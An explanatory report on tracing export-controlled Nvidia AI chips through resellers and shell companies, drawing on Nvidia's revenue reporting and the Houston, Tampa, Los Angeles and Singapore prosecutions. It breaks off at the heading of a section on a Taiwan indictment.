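# Tracing AI chip sales through resellers and shell companies to where the machines are

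## How AI chips are sold, and what records each sale leaves

AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors built to train and run artificial intelligence models. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the best-known ones, including the H100, H200, B200 and B300. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China since October 2022. Prosecutors, journalists and researchers have since tried to find out where particular chips went after Nvidia sold them, which is difficult because a chip usually passes through several companies before anyone uses it. Each company keeps records of only its own purchase and sale, and no public register links these records.

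*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power equal to that of one Nvidia H100. Analysts use it because chips differ too much for a plain count to mean much. Epoch AI bases the conversion on how many 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second. By that measure, 400 older A100s equal 126 H100-equivalents, while a batch of about 24,000 chips, a little over half of them B200s, equals about 44,000. The unit ignores memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal for some work. It also doesn't help investigators find a machine, because they need the number of physical chips and, better still, their serial numbers.

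### From Nvidia to the tenant

An ordinary, lawful sale of a server with eight H100s starts with TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, which makes the silicon to Nvidia's design. Nvidia sells the eight chips, already mounted on one large circuit board, to a server maker such as Super Micro, Dell or Gigabyte. The server maker adds ordinary processors, memory, network cards, power supplies and a case. Nvidia owns no part of the server once the server maker has paid for the board.

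The server maker sells the finished machine to a distributor, a wholesaler that has a warehouse and can give credit. The distributor sells it to a reseller, a company that buys chips or servers to sell to others. The reseller can do this without handling the server: it pays the distributor, bills its own customer a higher price, and has a freight company carry the server directly from the distributor to the customer.

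The customer in this example is a small cloud operator, a company that rents out the use of its computers over a network. It owns the server but no building, so it rents space, power and cooling from a colocation provider, a company that houses other people's machines in a data centre. The provider's staff keep the server behind a locked door and usually do not know what it is computing. A tenant, perhaps a start-up training a model, then rents all eight chips for three months and uses them from an office in another country.

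| Stage | Who owns the server | Who holds it | Who uses the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | Server maker | Server maker's factory | Nobody, apart from tests |
| Wholesale | Distributor | Distributor's warehouse | Nobody |
| Resale | Reseller | Often still the warehouse, or a freight company | Nobody |
| Installation | Cloud operator | Colocation provider | Cloud operator, for tests |
| Rental | Cloud operator | Colocation provider | Tenant |

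Real sales chains vary from this pattern. A leasing company may own the server on the cloud operator's behalf, or the server maker may sell without a distributor. Sometimes a sale passes through two resellers where one would do, and an investigator then has to ask why the extra one is there.

Nvidia's accounts record only the first sale in the chain. In its report for the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) separates direct customers, who buy from it, from indirect customers, who buy its products through direct customers. Server makers and distributors are direct customers. Cloud companies and AI developers appear in both groups, since some buy from Nvidia and others through a server maker. The small cloud operator above is an indirect customer, with three companies (server maker, distributor and reseller) between it and Nvidia. Nvidia may well learn the operator's name, for instance from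 a support request, but its accounts don't record a sale to the operator.

Nvidia has agreements with some cloud operators that specialise in AI work, which it calls AI clouds. The operators buy its hardware, and Nvidia commits to renting capacity on that hardware from them. They may take the capacity back and sell it to someone else at a higher price. Because Nvidia both supplies the machines and rents capacity on them, it has good reason to know where they are.

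### Five locations for one server

Suppose the cloud operator is a Singapore company with an American parent. Its accounts office in Singapore receives the invoice. The freight company delivers the server to a workshop in Taiwan, where technicians mount it in a rack with others. The rack then goes to Malaysia, where it runs. The tenant's engineers are in India.

The sale now has a billing address in Singapore and a shipping address in Taiwan, while the machine is in Malaysia and its user is in India. The buyer is registered in Singapore, and its parent company has its headquarters in the United States. This arrangement is legal and not unusual. But anyone who knows only one of these locations must guess the others, and Nvidia's sales to Singapore show how wrong such a guess can be.

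Until the autumn of 2025, Nvidia sorted its revenue by the country where it sent the bill. On that basis, Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* gives Singapore $23.68 billion for fiscal 2025 (the year to 26 January 2025), which was 18 per cent of the company's sales and more than China's share. Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Revenue by Geography* (2026) puts the figure for the twelve months to July 2025 at $33.2 billion, about a fifth of sales. Large groups often route invoices for a whole region, or the whole world, through one office, so these figures don't show how many chips are in Singapore.

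In the quarter to October 2025 Nvidia changed its method and began to sort revenue by the headquarters of its direct customers. It recalculated earlier years as well, and edgar.tools' *Segment Information* reproduces the result. The same twelve months therefore exist in two versions:

| Fiscal 2025, $ billion | By billing location | By customer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.26 | 77.48 |
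| Taiwan | 20.57 | 23.60 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.11 | 25.05 |
| Singapore | 23.68 | No separate line |
| Other | 7.88 | 4.37 |
| Total | 130.50 | 130.50 |

Comparing the two columns narrows down who was behind the Singapore invoices, although the differences between them don't reflect any movement of chips. Customers headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China, including those in Singapore itself, bought at most $4.4 billion worth, so at least $19.3 billion of what Nvidia billed to Singapore, more than four fifths, was for companies headquartered in those three places.

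The China line grows by $7.9 billion, so companies based in China bought at least that much through billing addresses elsewhere. This figure doesn't measure smuggling, because the totals include gaming cards and Nvidia was then lawfully selling China the H20, a weaker AI chip it had designed to stay within the export limits.

Grouping sales by the customer's headquarters can also mislead. For the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia reported $60.1 billion from customers based in the United States, $27.0 billion from Taiwan, $7.9 billion from China and $1.3 billion from everywhere else, and warned that the end customer and shipping location may be elsewhere. Taiwan accounts for 28 per cent of sales because so many server makers have their head offices there. If one of them built the example server, Nvidia books the sale under Taiwan, although the buyer, the machine and the user are all somewhere else.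 Neither method shows how many chips are running in a given country and for whom, which is what matters for export control.

### The records

To answer it, an investigator has to go to the records that each step leaves behind.

| Record | Who holds it | What it can establish | Who else can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice and payment | Seller, buyer and their banks | Parties, price, billing address | Auditors; investigators with legal powers |
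| End-user statement | Seller | The buyer's own account of who will use the goods, where and for what | BIS, on request |
| Customs entry | Customs agencies on both sides | Declared goods, value, sender and recipient | In some countries, anyone who buys trade data |
| Serial number | Nvidia and the server maker; anyone with access to the machine | Which chip is in which server, and who first bought it | Investigators who ask the manufacturer |
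| Warranty or support record | Nvidia, server maker | Who asked for help with which machine | Investigators who ask the manufacturer |
| Colocation lease | Colocation provider and its customer | Who rents which space, and from when | Few outsiders, unless a listed company discloses it |
| Power contract | Electricity supplier, colocation provider | How much electricity the site can draw | Sometimes regulators and planning offices |
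| Company registration | Public registry | Directors, registered shareholders, address | Usually anyone, often for a fee |
| Tender or award notice | Public-sector buyer | What the buyer wanted, and which supplier won | Anyone, while it stays online |
| Cloud account and login data | Cloud operator | Who pays for the use, and from which network addresses | Investigators with legal powers |

An invoice proves that two companies dealt with each other, but not that the buyer kept the goods. To follow the example server from Nvidia to the cloud operator, an investigator needs invoices from Nvidia, the server maker, the distributor and the reseller, possibly under four legal systems. Serial numbers link these records. Each chip has one, the server has another, and the server maker keeps a list of which chips went into which machine. An investigator can therefore use the number on a chip in a data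 centre to identify the first buyer, but cannot use it to find later buyers, because Nvidia's list does not change when a reseller sells the machine on.

The buyer writes and signs the end-user statement, so a dishonest buyer can lie in it. The statement is often most useful later, when an investigator compares it with a lease or a delivery note and finds that the buyer signed a false declaration.

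Companies file an export declaration with the US government when goods leave the United States, so the government has no declaration for a server shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Singapore, even though US export law still applies. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist (2025) proposed that BIS require a notice whenever anyone exports a controlled chip, re-exports it or transfers its ownership. Other countries' customs agencies do record such shipments, but their records are accurate only if companies describe the goods honestly. According to Grunewald and Fist, most of the Chinese chip sellers who spoke to reporters confirmed that they use shell companies abroad and simple tricks such as relabelling shipments as tea or toys. A shell company is a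 registered company with little or no business of its own, which holds or buys things for someone else. A company registry usually lists its directors, but the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it, may not appear in any record.

Outsiders can still learn a lot about these sales. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, combined Southeast Asian trade data with Chinese government records and company data, and identified three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China. Tenders are an unusually open source, because Chinese public institutions use them to advertise what they want to buy. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists one in which Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800 data-centre chips and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. The university had not yet awarded the contract,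 so the tender shows only that it wanted the chips. Minzu University of China had awarded a contract for a facial recognition server, but an award does not prove that the server was delivered.

Once the machines are running, repairs and electricity use can leave further records. When chips fail, owners go back to the manufacturer, and Nvidia drew $401 million from its warranty provision in the quarter to July 2026. An owner with something to hide can pay for repairs elsewhere, but electricity records are harder to avoid. An eight-H100 server draws roughly ten kilowatts at full load, so a power contract can show whether a data hall could run all the servers a company has bought, though not whose servers are in it.

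Enforcement officers need more than this. Grunewald and Fist list the identity of the exporter, the legal identities of the people in the transaction and the serial numbers of the devices. Outsiders can sometimes find the names, but serial numbers mostly stay in company files. BIS can demand files from companies within its reach. It can also make an end-use check, which is a visit or inquiry to confirm that the goods are at the place and with the party shown in the papers. But in June 2025 Grunewald and Fist counted only six BIS export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and they report that Chinese law and a US-China agreement limit BIS investigations inside China.

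### What a seller must find out

US law lets BIS require a licence to sell AI chips abroad, and BIS decides which chips, destinations and buyers need one. The October 2022 rules covered chips above certain performance limits, and servers containing them, when they went to China. A year later, BIS tightened the limits and extended the requirement to buyers in other countries whose parent company is headquartered in China, so the parent's location matters as well as the delivery address. The rules have changed several times since. The Commerce Department restricted the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction that July, as Epoch AI recounts, after which China limited imports of the chip.

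US export rules apply to items of US origin wherever they are, and to many foreign-made items whose production depended on US technology, which is why they can cover a chip made in a Taiwanese factory. Sending such an item from one foreign country to another is a re-export and can need a licence, as can handing it to a different user within the same foreign country. A Singapore reseller that sends the example server on to Shenzhen without the licence it needs has therefore broken US law, even if neither the company nor the server has ever been in the United States. This is called diversion, which means sending goods to a place or user other than the declared one, in breach of export rules. Epoch AI points out that Chinese law does not forbid trade in chips under US export control, so whoever then sells the server inside China commits no offence there.

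Remote access means using chips over a network from another place. According to Epoch AI, under the rules in force in April 2026, before BIS's licence rule of that November, Chinese customers could generally rent chips in data centres outside China, subject to limits on end use and checks against sanctions lists. The renter's location alone did not make a sale of the chips unlawful.

A server maker cannot track a machine through every resale, and the law does not hold it responsible for everything that happens to one. Much of its duty depends on what it knew. BIS defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and investigators may infer it when a company ignores facts in front of it or deliberately avoids learning them. BIS also publishes a list of warning signs, or "red flags", such as a customer with little business history, a product that does not fit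 the buyer's line of work, or a freight company as the final destination. A seller may generally rely on what the buyer has told it unless there are red flags, in which case it has to ask questions before it ships. C4ADS describes a stronger duty, writing that BIS rules require exporters to trace end users down the supply chain.

A seller that asks a buyer more questions may lose the order, and may also acquire the knowledge that makes it liable. Prosecutors can win a criminal case only if the company broke the rules wilfully. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving positive knowledge, but Grunewald and Fist write that it is reportedly reluctant to. They conclude that companies have an incentive to do only the checking that keeps them out of legal trouble, and that US chip firms often do not know where their products end up. In December 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate investigations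 subcommittee recommended that BIS charge companies with knowing violations when they fail to investigate red flags properly.

### Large cloud companies and small resellers

How easily a sale can be traced depends partly on how many companies the chips pass through. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia's revenue from data-centre products was $107.6 billion. Of that, $60.1 billion came from "hyperscale" customers, broadly the largest cloud and internet companies, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The other $47.5 billion came from AI clouds, industry and other enterprises, whose combined purchases had almost tripled in a year. The split is only a loose guide to which sales are easy to trace, since some AI clouds are large and well documented, and a hyperscale company may buy through a server maker.

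When a very large company buys directly, the sale leaves few invoices, and the buyer is usually also the operator. It runs the chips in buildings that it owns or leases for many years, and it wants repairs, software support and next year's chips from the same supplier. The sites are also too big to hide. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee part of the lease and power payments for a campus in Pike County, Ohio, up to a total of $105 billion. Its public quarterly report names the landlord's group (SB Energy), the tenant (an affiliate of OpenAI), the county, the power capacity of about 4.25 gigawatts and the length of the leases, years before the first machine arrives. The report doesn't identify who will use the chips. Records of a sale to a big cloud operator have the same gap, since only the operator knows who rents its chips.

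*Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry*, Liu's article for The Information, describes an order from an electric appliance company in eastern China. The company wanted 300 servers with eight H100s each, for $120 million, or $400,000 a server. US rules barred the sale, and the company went to a chip broker in Malaysia instead of Nvidia's authorised distributors. This is a press account and not a court finding, but it shows how a broker puts another company, in another country, between the manufacturer and the end customer. The order was big enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, according to press coverage of the deal quoted by Epoch AI. Many orders are much smaller. One vendor told The New York Times in 2024 that companies bought 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, which is 25 to 40 servers.

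## Houston: chips bought inside the United States by companies with no use for them

The Malaysian broker in Liu's account put a foreign company between Nvidia and a Chinese customer. Smugglers have also bought chips through companies inside the United States, where the sale needs no export licence and the seller files no export declaration. The best-documented example comes from Houston. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced in *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* that Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. These were the first US convictions for diverting AI chips. The wider investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, also led to charges against Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who deny them.

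### From a dormant company to Hong Kong

Hsu founded Hao Global in November 2014, but it did no business for almost ten years. In October 2024 it began buying AI chips, operating from a vacant office suite in Sugar Land, a suburb of Houston, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*, which draws on court documents. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) reports that the order was for 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s, at a total price of $160,815,000. The 7,032 chips cost about $22,900 each on average and were enough for 879 eight-chip servers.

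The supplier was in North Carolina. Hsu acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the United States without a licence. Prosecutors say Hsu also gave false end-user statements that the chips would stay in the country.

According to court documents, Hsu travelled to North Carolina on 12 November 2024 to inspect the chips in the first sale, which was worth $10.8 million. He then sent shipping papers that described them as ordinary computer servers. The chips left for Singapore on 25 November and went on to Hong Kong without the required licence. On 24 February 2025, Commerce Department agents stopped another shipment, of 32 chips, in Atlanta.

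Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers that prosecutors traced to China. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* adds that the money arrived through bank accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore, and that Hsu's pretext was lawful resale to customers in the United States, Malaysia and Thailand.

### The New Jersey warehouse

Two BIS agents describe the next part of the route in sworn statements. O'Neill (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, sets out the case against Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. Fox (2025), in a separate *Criminal Complaint*, sets out the case against Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company. The agents had to show only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial.

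Both agents leave out the Houston company's name, but the details match Hao Global. On 14 March 2025, less than three weeks after the Atlanta seizure, the company arranged to collect more chips from the supplier. The chips reached a logistics company's warehouse in New York the next day. The orders that the logistics company received for such goods usually gave the number, weight and size of the pallets, but not their contents. A Hong Kong logistics company had paid the Houston company at least $1.5 million directly, and the agents say the Hong Kong company was also the customer for chips passing through another of the warehouses, in New Jersey.

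On 12 May 2025 an undercover agent watched workers at the warehouse cover Nvidia's labels with labels for a nonexistent brand. O'Neill alleges that Gong had hired them. On 13 May BIS detained the goods, worth more than $30 million. The only paperwork agents found there was an invoice naming an Australian company as the buyer of 100 H200s and two bills of lading from a Massachusetts retailer, so Hao Global was probably not the only source of the chips.

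None of these papers named the owner, but the detention prompted people who wanted the goods back to make contact. Fox writes that unknown callers kept asking about the goods, and that one man, who believed the undercover agent had stolen them, offered $1 million for their release if he could have them inspected first. Yuan allegedly helped find six inspectors, at least four of them his employees, and agreed that they should not mention China. He also allegedly discussed giving BIS a false account of the customer.

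Investigators found another lead in export declarations. An exporter or its agent must file one for any shipment that is worth $2,500 or more or that needs a licence. The declaration describes the goods and gives their destination and the classification number that determines whether they need a licence. From March to May 2025, a New York shipping company filed declarations for "adapters" going to an air freight site near Toronto airport. The company stated that no licence was necessary and left the classification number blank.

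They also named a Colorado company as the exporter. Agents went to its address and found a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company. They could find no valid bank account or business activity for it. One related shipment listed the Hong Kong logistics company as the final recipient. O'Neill believes, because the shipment's description matched the false labels, that it contained Nvidia chips, but nobody opened the boxes.

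The complaints describe the trade only as far as the Hong Kong company and an affiliated supplier of AI equipment in Shenzhen. The Wire China reports that later court documents name the Chinese company that sought many of the chips, but the buyer's name does not establish which data centre the chips are in.

### Ordered, diverted and delivered

The $160 million figure in nearly every account of the case is the value of the order. The chips that reached China were worth much less.

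| Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $160.8 million (7,032 chips) | Chips Hao Global agreed to buy | Click2Houston |
| $53 million | What it paid the supplier | Covering Katy News |
| At least $60 million | Chips it bought from the supplier, according to BIS | O'Neill |
| More than $50 million | Transfers to Hao Global that began in China | Justice Department |
| About $50 million | Chips that investigators think reached China | Click2Houston |
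| 1,776 chips | Arrivals in China, from the plea documents | Epoch AI |
| About $100 million | Further exports that investigators say they prevented | Click2Houston |

Another $50 million figure is the value of what was seized. The Houston prosecutors' headline gives this as more than $50 million in advanced GPUs, but the Justice Department's Washington release, which has the same title, makes clear that the total includes cash.

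Epoch AI's count of 1,776 chips is a quarter of the number ordered. It is lower than the investigators' estimate of $50 million implies, since that sum would buy almost 2,200 chips at the order's average price. The mix of models may explain part of the gap, because H200s cost more. The $100 million of prevented exports is close to the $108 million that Hao Global had not paid, so most of those chips probably never left the supplier.

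Order size shows how many chips a buyer wanted and perhaps how much money backed the order. The diverted quantity counts every chip sent off its declared route, including the 32 stopped in Atlanta, so it measures how often the controls failed at the point of sale. Only chips that arrive add to the computing power available in China. Prosecutors have little reason to separate these quantities, because US law punishes attempted illegal exports as well as completed ones. They say that Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million of chips.

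This distinction is easily lost when other people repeat the number. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), wrote that the network had smuggled at least $160 million of chips out of the country. Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, gives a total that matches the sum of $3.89 million in wire transfers from a Tampa case, the $160 million Houston order, and $810 million of servers that prosecutors say went to China in two other cases. His $974 million therefore combines payments, orders and alleged deliveries.

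### The state of the Houston cases

Hsu and Hao Global entered their pleas on 10 October 2025. Hsu agreed to cooperate, which could shorten his sentence, and remained on bond. The court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026. He faced up to ten years in prison for smuggling, and the company faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain.

Gong is charged with conspiracy to smuggle, and Yuan with conspiracy to violate the export control law. Both pleaded not guilty. According to Fox, Yuan's part in the conspiracy began on 21 May 2025, after the New Jersey detention, so the original complaint does not accuse him of arranging Hsu's earlier shipments.

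On the day prosecutors announced the case, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China. Defence lawyers argued that records of Trump's dealings with Nvidia and China might help prove their client's innocence. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reports that Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished White House communications, and had indicated that he would dismiss the case if they didn't. Prosecutors replied that the communications were privileged, and that exports to China needed a licence at the time of the alleged offences, whatever the president decided later.

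Hoyt withdrew the demand on 15 June 2026, the day the trial was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). He also postponed the trial without setting a new date.

That dispute concerned what prosecutors had to disclose. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that a judge in one of the US chip cases has also excluded key evidence, but it does not identify the case or give the reason.

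### Tampa and Los Angeles

In Tampa, the buyer was Janford Realtor, which prosecutors say never completed a property deal despite its name. In November 2025 they charged four people with conspiracy, smuggling and money laundering, alleging that the group sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025 (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Investigators stopped two further attempts, one involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other 50 H200s. Here too, the total number of chips in the charges overstates how many arrived.

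There have been at least two cases in Los Angeles. In August 2025 prosecutors charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran ALX Solutions from the suburb of El Monte. The Justice Department reported that neither entered a plea at the first hearing. ALX started within weeks of the October 2022 controls and sent 21 shipments over the next twenty months, according to Wccftech's *U.S. Bust Snares Duo Behind Secret GPU Pipeline Feeding China's AI Factories*.

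The Sun Malaysia's *Two Chinese nationals charged for illegal Nvidia AI chip exports to China* reports that ALX bought more than 200 H100s from Super Micro and declared that its customers were in Singapore and Japan. A 2023 invoice for $28,453,855 named a customer in Singapore. US export control officers there could not confirm that the goods had arrived, and found no such company at the address. Even at $50,000 each, the invoiced amount would buy almost 570 H100s, so either the invoice also covered other goods or ALX bought far more than 200.

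Prosecutors say that ALX's money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024, and not from the companies that accepted the shipments (Al Jazeera, *US charges Chinese nationals with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*).

The other case is newer and larger. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) reports that prosecutors allege $300 million of Nvidia servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore on false paperwork. Faisal names the company as Earthmade Computer and its head as Greg Lui. This is probably the Los Angeles case EconoTimes describes, in which the papers looked valid when the goods left because exports to Malaysia and Singapore did not then need a licence. An exporter who falsely names such a destination can ship without applying for a licence, so BIS has no application to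 examine. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to both countries would need a licence unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

### What a seller could have seen

Investigators used bank records, seized phones and an undercover agent. A seller has none of these, but it can check the buyer before shipping, and the details of the four companies suggest which checks are worth making.

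A company's age is a poor guide to whether it is a genuine buyer. Hao Global was ten years old, so it would have passed a check of its founding date. ALX was new, but so were many honest AI start-ups in 2023. It was more telling that Hao Global had done nothing in those ten years, which a seller could have discovered by asking for accounts or earlier customers. A real start-up would also have little of either, but it could normally introduce its investors and explain what it wanted to compute.

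Checking the buyer's line of business would have caught Janford from the name on the order. It would not have helped with Earthmade Computer, whose name suits a company buying chips. Few AI start-ups would fail this check, although a property company moving into data centres might have to explain its order.

The source of payment is the strongest evidence in these cases and the hardest for a seller to see. Hao Global's bank could see transfers arriving from abroad, but the company probably paid its supplier from an American account. Many honest start-ups also have investors in Singapore or elsewhere in Asia. Foreign money becomes suspicious when the transfers match particular orders or come from a freight company. A seller can ask how a company with no past sales will pay for $160 million of chips, and whether anyone else is providing the money.

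For large orders, the most useful question is where the machines will run. At roughly ten kilowatts each, Hao Global's 879 servers would have needed almost nine megawatts before cooling, but the company had an empty office. An honest start-up rarely owns a data centre, but it should have a colocation lease or at least a quotation for one. The check is much weaker for small orders, because 200 H100s fill only 25 servers, which many colocation providers could house at short notice.

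Resellers are harder to judge because they don't need a data centre. Hsu presented himself as a reseller. The seller has to ask the same questions about a reseller's customer, and someone has to check the answers. In the ALX case, a visit to the Singapore address before shipment might have been enough of a check.

BIS's red flags apply to sales inside the United States too, since one of them is a buyer who is evasive about whether the goods are for domestic use or export. Another is delivery to a freight company, which the Houston supplier may have missed because the buyer arranged its own collection. Arnold & Porter advise sellers to identify the end user even when the buyer is American, and to consider asking for an end-use certificate. Hsu allegedly gave false certificates, so a certificate protects the seller only if someone checks it.

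Sellers sometimes stop an order. Gerut describes a case in which prosecutors allege that three men, Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, using supposed customers in Thailand. About 600 of the servers contained chips that needed an export licence for China. The order was worth more than Hao Global's, but one company's compliance controls blocked it. The men then allegedly tried to order 500 more servers, but that deal also failed.

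## Singapore and Taiwan: servers that left their declared route

Prosecutors in the American cases could charge the illegal export itself. Singapore's prosecutors could not do this for servers that passed through the city on their way to Malaysia, because Singapore does not enforce export controls that another country has adopted on its own. They instead charged the buyers with deceiving the suppliers. To prove this, they must show what the buyers told Dell and Super Micro and that it was false, but they do not have to show where the servers are now. Taiwan's prosecutors charged people over exports to China, so the destination matters much more in their cases, and they have said how many servers reached China.

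### The Singapore charges

The case began with an anonymous tip-off. On 26 February 2025 officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people. Prosecutors brought the first charges the next day, against three men, as the Singapore Police Force announced in *Three men to be charged for fraud by false representation* (2025). Two of them, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, were the chief executive and head of sales of Aperia, a group of three Singapore companies. The third, Li Ming, a Chinese national, controlled a separate company called Luxuriate Your Life, according to police. In April 2026 prosecutors also charged Jenny Lim, Aperia's chief financial officer.

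The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) alleges that between November 2023 and February 2025 Wei, Woon and Lim told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. The 2025 charges concerned only Dell and Super Micro. The charge sheets, quoted in techpartner.news' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*, accuse the men of falsely assuring the suppliers that the goods would go only to the authorised recipient or end users.

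The Singapore Police Force alleges that Li gave Super Micro a different assurance, telling the company twice in November 2023 that he worked for Luxuriate Your Life and that it would keep the servers itself and lease them out. Leasing companies own servers, so this story would have explained why a company with that name wanted them and why other companies would be using them.

On 13 March 2025, prosecutors told a court that the case involved transactions worth $390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). That figure does not show how many servers left their declared route, but it is large compared with the value of Nvidia hardware physically delivered to Singapore. A trade minister told Parliament in February 2025 that such deliveries made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, according to AsiaOne's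 *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Based on Nvidia's fiscal 2025 sales, that would be less than $1.3 billion.

| Defendant | Role, according to police | First charged | Charges by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei | Chief executive, Aperia | February 2025 | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering |
| Aaron Woon | Head of sales, Aperia | February 2025 | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Li Ming | Controller, Luxuriate Your Life | February 2025 | 2 of fraud, 1 of fraudulent trading, 2 others |
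| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia | April 2026 | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Three Aperia companies | Buyers of the servers | July 2026 | 8 of fraud in total |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Buyer of servers | July 2026 | 2 of fraud |
| Shi Bingzhe | Officer of Superphi and NJ Global Financial | November 2026 | 41 of money laundering |
| Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Acquired servers from Aperia | November 2026 | 6 and 35 of money laundering |

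Police have had more success tracing the money, some of which stayed in Singapore. They allege that Wei put S$38 million (about US$29 million) of criminal proceeds into a house worth S$55 million, and they have barred its sale.

Wei and the three Aperia companies are contesting every charge. According to *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026), their lawyers said the deals involved suppliers and customers in the United States and elsewhere and had to comply with several countries' rules, and asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account. The court scheduled their pre-trial conferences for 14 August 2026.

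### Beyond Malaysia

Five days after the raids, the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore and that the servers had then gone to Malaysia. He said they might contain Nvidia chips and that Malaysia might not be their final destination. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," he said, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). Singapore had asked the United States for the suppliers' documents and Malaysia for information on where the servers went next.

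The public position had changed little twenty months later. On 12 November 2026 the Ministry of Home Affairs published *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), a statement about a Singapore cloud company that police had investigated as part of the same inquiry. According to the statement, the companies under investigation exported the servers through Singapore to Malaysia without putting them on the Singapore market. Police had then tried to find out whether the servers went from Malaysia to somewhere else, but the ministry did not give an answer.

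Singapore authorities said part of the difficulty was that Super Micro had given police "limited cooperation". They asked US authorities for help with the company in July 2025 and several times from September, but say they have received little. The title of Prior's *Singapore Authorities Contradict Super Micro's (NASDAQ: SMCI) Cooperation Claims* (2026) indicates that Super Micro has claimed it did cooperate. Without Super Micro's serial-number records, officers who find a server in a Malaysian data centre may be unable to tell whether it belongs to the case.

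In March 2025 Shanmugam was mainly concerned with customs-related declarations to Singapore's own agencies about the servers' final destination. To prove such a declaration false, prosecutors need evidence of where the servers went. They can prove that Aperia was not the end user by showing that it passed the servers on, and some of the evidence for that should be in Singapore. This may be why the charges so far concern statements to suppliers. Singapore Customs was also investigating possible customs offences in February 2025, but none of the charges since then is for a customs offence.

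### The 917 servers

In November 2026 prosecutors brought the newest charges, against Shi Bingzhe and two more companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, over 917 servers. Police allege that Aperia International passed the servers to the two companies in 41 separate deals, the first in May 2024 and the last in February 2025, and that the buyers had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud (EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026)). Shi faces money-laundering charges because the servers are the alleged proceeds. Shi and the companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

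If the allegation is right, investigators now know one more owner in the chain. It would also support the earlier fraud charges, since a company that transfers 917 servers to other companies was probably not their end user. But the transfer doesn't show where the servers were. Both new companies are in Singapore, yet the servers could have been in a warehouse in Malaysia when they changed hands.

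The batches were small, averaging 22 servers. NJ Global Financial accounts for 35 of the 41 charges. A finance company is an odd buyer of AI servers unless it leases them out, and a supplier that knew of the sale could have asked to see the leases.

Dividing $390 million by 917 gives about $425,000 a server, close to the $400,000 that the Malaysian broker's customer was to pay for a server with eight H100s. The two Singapore figures may cover many of the same servers, though they come from different stages of the case and the $390 million also includes Li's purchases. If each server held eight chips, the 917 servers held 7,336, slightly more than Hao Global ordered in Houston.

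Li may link the Aperia and Megaspeed cases. Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese National Linked To Nvidia Chip Network* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that he was deeply involved in Megaspeed's business.

### The Keelung indictment

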